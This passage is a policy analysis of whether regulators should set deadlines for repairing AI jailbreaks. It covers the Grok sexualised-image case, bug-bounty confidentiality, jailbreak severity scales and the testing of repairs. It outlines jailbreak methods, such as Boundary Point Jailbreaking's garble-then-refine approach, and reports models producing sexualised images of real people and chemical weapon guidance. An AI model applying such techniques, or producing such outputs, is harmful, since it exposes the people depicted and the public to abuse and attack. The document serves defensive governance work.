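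| Two of the Brazilian authorities | 11 February | Prove that the repair works | 5 business days |

All the numbers of days apply to reports, explanations or procedures. When the authorities asked for the repair itself, they wanted it immediately.

India also demanded an audit of Grok's technical design, according to Tech Policy Press' *India Cautiously Locks Horns With X Over Grok Undressing Controversy*. A newspaper report carried by LexisNexis says the ministry extended its deadline to 7 January. X sent a long reply, but another report on LexisNexis says it lacked important information, including what X had done about Grok and how it would prevent a recurrence.

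Ofcom got its answer on time, on 9 January, and opened a formal investigation three days later (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block a site. But it has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before it can find a breach, so the four-day deadline covered only the first step of a much longer process.

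X changed Grok in stages. On 9 January it limited the chatbot's public image replies to paying subscribers, though other users could still edit pictures elsewhere on X and in the Grok app. Around 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing, and it applied part of the change by country. Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. X later told Brazil that it had blocked such images worldwide for all users on 20 January, 18 days after India told it to stop them at once.

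X attributed the delay to problems familiar to anyone who builds safety classifiers. Users got round the safeguards with prompts that looked harmless, and the system had trouble judging how much clothing a person was wearing. X decided to protect minors first and adults afterwards.

By then Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had blocked Grok altogether. They restored access between 21 January and 1 February, after the company promised or made changes. Unlike a request for a report, a block makes the company lose users every day until the regulator is satisfied, which gives it a reason to hurry. All three blocks were in place on 20 January, but X was under pressure from many governments at once, so nobody can tell how much the blocks contributed.

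### Testing whether the repair worked

Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, tested X's platform repeatedly rather than rely on the company's account. In a joint recommendation of 20 January, ANPD, federal prosecutors (MPF) and the consumer protection secretariat (Senacon) stated that X's measures had failed those tests.

X replied on 27 January, saying it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. The authorities found that it had supplied no technical documents showing that the fix worked, and their own preliminary tests still produced sexualised images. On 11 February, ANPD and Senacon therefore ordered X to document how effective its measures were within five business days or risk fines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*.

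The clearest figure comes from a Reuters test that Dias recounts. Six reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves in mid-January and again on 27 and 28 January, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. Dias gives a single figure for the whole test, so we can't tell how much the change of 20 January helped. Even so, a two-thirds failure rate is far from the complete block that X described to Brazil.

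The January recommendation and the February order both called for X to prevent the images and set no percentage that would count as success, so in principle a single failure is a breach. That standard is easier to defend for sexual images of children than for most kinds of output, but a regulator applying it cannot distinguish a company that has blocked 99.9% of requests from one that has hardly tried.

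X's Brazilian subsidiary also disputed that it was the right company to receive the orders. It argued that it "does not possess technical or legal means" to change how the platform works, and that xAI operated Grok. Brazil's authorities rejected this, and legal experts quoted by Dias called it weak because X and Grok are so closely integrated. Even if this argument fails, a regulator that addresses its deadline to a local office may lose weeks to it before anyone changes the safeguards.

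A five-day deadline led to a review lasting months. By April, ANPD was still reviewing evidence that was largely the company's own declarations, and it expected a preliminary decision by the end of June, according to *Brazil's probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Grok was a relatively easy case for a regulator. Any official with a photograph could test the safeguards in minutes, and existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and child abuse covered the images. A regulator needs specialists to test whether a repaired model still helps with nerve agents or attacks on power grids, and it has to handle the dangerous answers the model may give. It may also have no law to rely on until somebody uses those answers.

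### Whether any law requires a fix by a date

None of these AI laws gives a developer a set number of days to fix a jailbreak after finding it. The EU's limit of 15 working days comes closest, but it starts with an official order and applies only if the system breaches the Act. The Commission could set a date when it asks a developer to mitigate a systemic risk, and Chinese officials could do the same when they enforce a developer's duty to correct unlawful output. In both cases, the developer would learn its deadline only after the problem had appeared.

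Laws outside AI regulation don't set a deadline for repairing AI models either. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown, but it doesn't require the developer to repair the model that produced it. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to fix flaws isn't in force yet and sets no number of days. The export control order against Fable 5 didn't require a repair.

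California's SB 53 could create an enforceable deadline indirectly. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and the state can penalise them for not following it. If a developer's framework promised to block any confirmed universal jailbreak within seven days, California could enforce that promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to leave it out. US medical device makers also propose their own patch timelines, but the FDA can reject a plan before the product goes on sale. California has no such approval step.

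## Reporting channels, severity scales and proposed deadlines for jailbreaks

If a law gave developers 30 days to fix a jailbreak, whoever found it would need somewhere to report it. The developer and the regulator would have to agree on what the finder had found and how serious it was. Someone, preferably not the developer, would then have to test the fix. Software security has had most of these arrangements for decades, but for jailbreaks they are new or missing. Several date from the weeks after the Fable 5 dispute.

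### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the most thorough study of AI companies' reporting rules. It covers 264 companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner. The researchers looked for each company's policy in the file where websites post security contacts, on platforms that host bug bounties (programmes that pay people for reporting flaws), and through web searches. They found a policy or at least a contact address for 168 companies and nothing for the other 96 (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

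Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them. By contrast, ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, and all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of that. Companies readily accept reports of an AI flaw when it breaks a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer's data from another.

The companies gave reasons for excluding AI flaws. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Meta excluded results that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI excluded problems that "cannot be fixed directly". Google's first reason makes much less sense for a model that might explain how to build a weapon, whose victims need not be users, than for a website, where a flaw matters because it exposes other users. Meta's objection is easier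 to meet, because a finder can report how often a technique works.

The 36% figure makes the leading developers look worse than they are. Among companies that supply models, only 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI flaws. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report, as the coding tool Cursor has done. The study also ends in August 2025 and doesn't cover what private programmes accept. But it shows that even policies that mention AI promise little about repairs. About 65% of them give a time for responding to a report, but that response may be only a reply.

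Many applications run on another company's model, so a finder may send a report to a company that can't fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward such reports or say whose model they use. A deadline for the model's developer would do little good if the application maker took a month to forward the report.

### Confidentiality agreements

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into a programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit findings without seeing how the company will grade them. Anthropic's programme grew out of an invitation-only search for universal jailbreaks, which HackerOne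 described in *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

The agreements have no end date. Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks "without express consent", and OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. By contrast, someone who finds a software vulnerability usually keeps it confidential for a few months and can tell other affected companies in the meantime.

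The companies' main reason for secrecy is that anyone can use a working jailbreak published before the developer has blocked it, and that reason is sound. In its general bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree the timing with the company, to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reasoning for the period before a fix. A developer could argue that it also applies afterwards, because a blocked jailbreak may still work on other models or help an attacker find a variant. That would justify keeping the exact prompts secret, but not stopping a researcher from saying that a jailbreak existed and took the developer six weeks to block, or from telling a government.

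Anthropic has shown that a more open programme is possible. After the Fable 5 dispute, it began accepting cybersecurity jailbreaks from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. Finders aren't paid, but they may publish once they have agreed the timing, and they may report the same technique to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. Another likely reason is that security professionals routinely exchange exploit code, whereas a detailed answer about a nerve agent is dangerous in itself, even after the jailbreak is fixed.

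At other companies, someone who reports a jailbreak may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, included redacted evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google takes reports through a feedback button under each answer or a form for legal complaints, and neither lets the finder describe a technique. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at most developers but still finds that they dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act.

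Both writers have a stake in how jailbreaks are reported. Barton-Cooper finds them, and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments, so a busier reporting system would bring it work. But their quotations from the agreements don't depend on their good faith, and the agreements are why there is so little other evidence.

### Deciding what counts as one jailbreak

A CVE identifier identifies the software flaw a deadline covers. Jailbreaks have no equivalent, and one would be hard to create. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A regulator that counted each combination as a separate finding would give the developer hundreds of deadlines at once. The regulator could instead treat them all as one weakness, but the developer might never finish fixing it.

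The most practical unit for a deadline is probably a technique on a named model, with example prompts showing what the technique includes. CNAS proposes that government testers reproduce each reported attack and its variants and try them on other companies' models, which would produce such a set of examples. Two reports with different wording could then share one deadline if the same fix stopped both attacks. Somebody would still have to judge borderline cases, and the developer would want to call a new technique an old one.

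### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), the company is writing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. The scale rates each finding on four axes. The table draws on the draft and on a summary in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

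| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with public tools or weaker models | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
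| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 and the grader doesn't score the other axes.

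Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. One is a prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour. It gets full marks for discoverability because it is publicly shared, and it scores high on breadth because it works for many kinds of attack. It is also easy to turn into an attack, since users only have to paste it in. Together with a large capability gain, these scores put it at CJS-4. The other example gets a model to explain a database attack that common tutorials already teach. It is also public and easy to use, but it is rated CJS-0 because it adds nothing to what an attacker can look up.

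The total score sets a minimum severity level. Graders can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with others. This rule makes it harder for a developer to downgrade a finding after scoring it, though the developer can still score it leniently.

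A third reason for raising a jailbreak's severity level is that it is unlikely to be fixed soon. This makes sense for a warning, since users and governments are exposed for longer. But if the scale were used to set deadlines, the jailbreaks that take longest to fix would get the shortest deadlines. A regulator using the scale would need to grade danger separately from difficulty of repair, or apply the short deadline only to a temporary block.

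Discoverability raises a similar problem. A severe jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, and its severity level may rise as soon as somebody leaks it. The shorter deadline would then start only after attackers had the technique. CISA's rules also shorten deadlines when attacks begin, but they give agencies three days to fix some flaws that nobody is yet known to have exploited.

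The scale also doesn't settle the argument over Fable 5. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If a grader looks only at the answers in that report, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. If the same technique could have unlocked attacks that only Fable 5's underlying model can carry out, the finding might have reached CJS-3 or CJS-4. So a grader would have to try the technique on hard targets before scoring it.

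### Other scales

Four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended, CNAS proposed its own four axes for the US government to use. They cover every field, including biological and chemical weapons.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the answers add to what attackers can already get? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does the technique work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or several |
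| Does it work on long tasks as well as single questions? | – | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly diffusion |
| How easily can people get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The main addition in the CNAS axes is depth. UK AISI's jailbreak for Fable 5 at first worked only on single questions, and within days the institute had extended it to tasks with several steps. The extended version would rate as more serious on the CNAS axes. Anthropic's scale reflects the difference only in part, by giving more points to techniques that work on many tasks, which are therefore more likely to cover every step of an attack. But CNAS assigns no points or levels, so two officials could apply its axes to the same jailbreak and reach different conclusions.

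The bounty programme 0DIN already uses an older scale, described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, that scores techniques from 0 to 10. The number of companies and models affected accounts for 40% of the score, the range of subjects for 30% and the danger of the answers for another 30%. A technique that produced the most dangerous answers on every subject, but worked on almost no other company's models, would score little more than 6. This weighting suits a buyer comparing jailbreaks, but it suits deadlines less well, because a developer's duty to fix its own model shouldn't depend on whether its rivals have the same weakness.

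The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that Anthropic and its partners would own the scale by which others judge their products. It would prefer the work to move to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, though the newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's project to score AI flaws. That scoring system had reached version 0.8 by the summer. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another rating modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This could give developers a common scale, but the industry would still control it.

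The newsletter also warns that a jailbreak score may have the same defect as CVSS. None of Anthropic's four axes measures whether criminals are already using the technique.

### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could have done so. The same result today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

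The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the general point that a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice. Models improve so fast that this could take months instead of years. The change also affects what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic means Fable 5 to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so the list of forbidden answers should shrink as those models improve.

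A fixed deadline fits badly with such a scale. Suppose a rule gives developers 14 days to fix a CJS-3 jailbreak and sets no deadline for CJS-0. A developer confirms a CJS-3 finding on 1 March, so the fix is due on 15 March. On 9 March another company releases a model that will do the same tasks for anyone who asks. If the regulator keeps the deadline, the developer has to block work that attackers can now do elsewhere, and defenders lose a useful tool. If the regulator regrades the finding as CJS-0, the deadline disappears, and other developers learn that delaying can spare them a fix.

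The second option has a worse consequence if the baseline includes models with weak safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. If an attacker can get an answer from Grok for $300, a jailbreak that gets the same answer from Fable 5 adds almost nothing. This describes the attacker's position fairly, but every developer could use it to excuse its own jailbreaks by pointing to another developer's. A rule on deadlines should therefore compare a finding only with what other tools do without being jailbroken.

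The baseline can also make an old jailbreak more serious. A technique that unlocked only routine work on one model may unlock expert work on the developer's next model. The regulator could keep the original deadline unless an independent grader cancels it, and require every unresolved technique to be regraded before the developer releases a more capable model.

### Testing the repair

A developer can't guarantee that a repaired model is free of jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't cover how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, so a deadline can still require the developer to make that search much harder.

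Several outside groups now measure safeguards regularly. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests a system with and without publicly known jailbreaks and reports how far its safety score drops. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test questions private, so developers can't train on them. In its November tests on chemical weapons, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 12 tries on the first model and 50 on the second.

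These tests grade whole models, so a good result doesn't show that a developer has fixed a particular technique. To check that, a tester could take the search that found the jailbreak, run it before and after the repair, and compare how many attempts each run took. A developer that had blocked only the reported wording would improve very little on this test. UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the method behind the attacks of early 2026, suits this kind of test well. As CNAS explains, the attacker garbles a batch of harmful requests until some get past the safeguards. The attacker then adjusts the attack text to keep the share getting through high while removing the garbling, until the requests read normally and still work.

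The tester should also check how many harmless requests the repaired model refuses. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that weighs refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones, and includes common jailbreak techniques. A developer that tightened its classifier too far would score better on harmful requests but worse on harmless ones. A regulator would need both scores, because a single combined score can hide this tradeoff.

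### Who would run the process

The US government has begun building an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, mainly for software flaws rather than jailbreaks. President Trump's order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA to set it up. It is supposed to keep AI-driven searches for software flaws from duplicating each other, confirm what they find and coordinate the release of patches. At the end of June, *Policy Pulse* described it as still taking shape. The clearinghouse might help the maintainers who are struggling with thousands of AI-found flaws, but its tasks don't cover jailbreaks, which are weaknesses in the model itself. The Cyber Director's office was separately preparing rules for disclosing sensitive findings that AI produces.

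CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to handle jailbreaks through a permanent process. The two agencies would take in reports, reproduce and grade the jailbreaks, inform the rest of the government and decide when to tell the public. They would also meet developers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Depending on the grade, the government might ask for a patch, limit access to verified users or, at the extreme, take the model offline. These agencies can handle classified information and dangerous answers, which most outside groups can't. But CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls on Fable 5. *Policy Pulse* also reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations after the June order, although it did publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. If the results stayed secret, nobody outside could tell whether the government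 held every developer to the same deadline.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent organisation, partly funded by the developers, that would check who was submitting reports, grade the reports on a common scale, and notify every affected company and government at once. People who found jailbreaks would stay silent for a limited period, then get public credit and a reward. Developers that fund the organisation might expect leniency from it. The payment card industry accepts a similar conflict of interest when merchants hire their own assessors.

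In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC is used to dealing with many companies at once, and it has the standing to publish a flaw if a company ignores the report. It usually waits 45 days before publishing, which would give jailbreaks something close to a deadline. But developers don't have to take part, and publishing an unfixed jailbreak after 45 days could give everyone a working attack. A short notice that names the model and the severity but withholds the prompt would be safer and would still embarrass a developer that had done nothing.

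Until one of these bodies is working, developers mostly oversee themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that their published safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. A repair time promised in such a framework would mean little, because nobody outside the company would see when the developer received the jailbreak report.

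### Whether to set a number of days

None of these proposals specifies a repair time. CNAS asks for a "stronger, swifter response" to greater risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to keep quiet for as long as a fix reasonably takes, and say that their organisation would provide a basis for "mandatory fix timelines", but they don't suggest any. This caution is understandable, because no developer has published how long its repairs take, and a regulator would now have to guess whether to allow seven days or 60.

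The case for a deadline rests on reports like the one xAI never properly answered. Criminals already use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite accounts of Boko Haram training its members to jailbreak models for help with explosives, and of Russian criminals using jailbreaks in cyberattacks. Project Zero's records suggest that software makers work to a deadline when they have one, and AI developers would probably do the same. A deadline would also produce dates that outsiders could compare. Legal scholars noted in 2024 that companies have a perverse incentive not to document risks, because doing so creates evidence for people who later sue them. A deadline might counteract this by penalising developers that ignore reports, which would give them a reason to acknowledge them.

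The most serious objection to deadlines is over-blocking, because a developer with two days left and no precise repair can always meet the deadline by refusing more requests. Developers may also be tempted to patch only what the regulator will test. Good tests reduce both problems, but they take time, and the tester would have to be ready whenever a developer finished a repair. It might be better to allow a crude block for the first few weeks and require the developer to loosen it by a second date.

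A deadline could also reduce the number of reports. If it started when the developer received a report, companies with open channels and generous bounties would face the most deadlines, and a company could avoid them entirely by having no channel. Developers could respond by closing their programmes or accepting fewer researchers. Starting the deadline when an independent body confirms the finding would remove most of the advantage of having no channel, provided the body accepted reports about every developer's models.

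Finders, too, might withhold reports for fear of causing another withdrawal like Fable 5's. But a known deadline with a limited penalty would be less frightening than an order by telephone. Developers also have a reason to support such a deadline, since the alternative they have experienced gave Anthropic 90 minutes.
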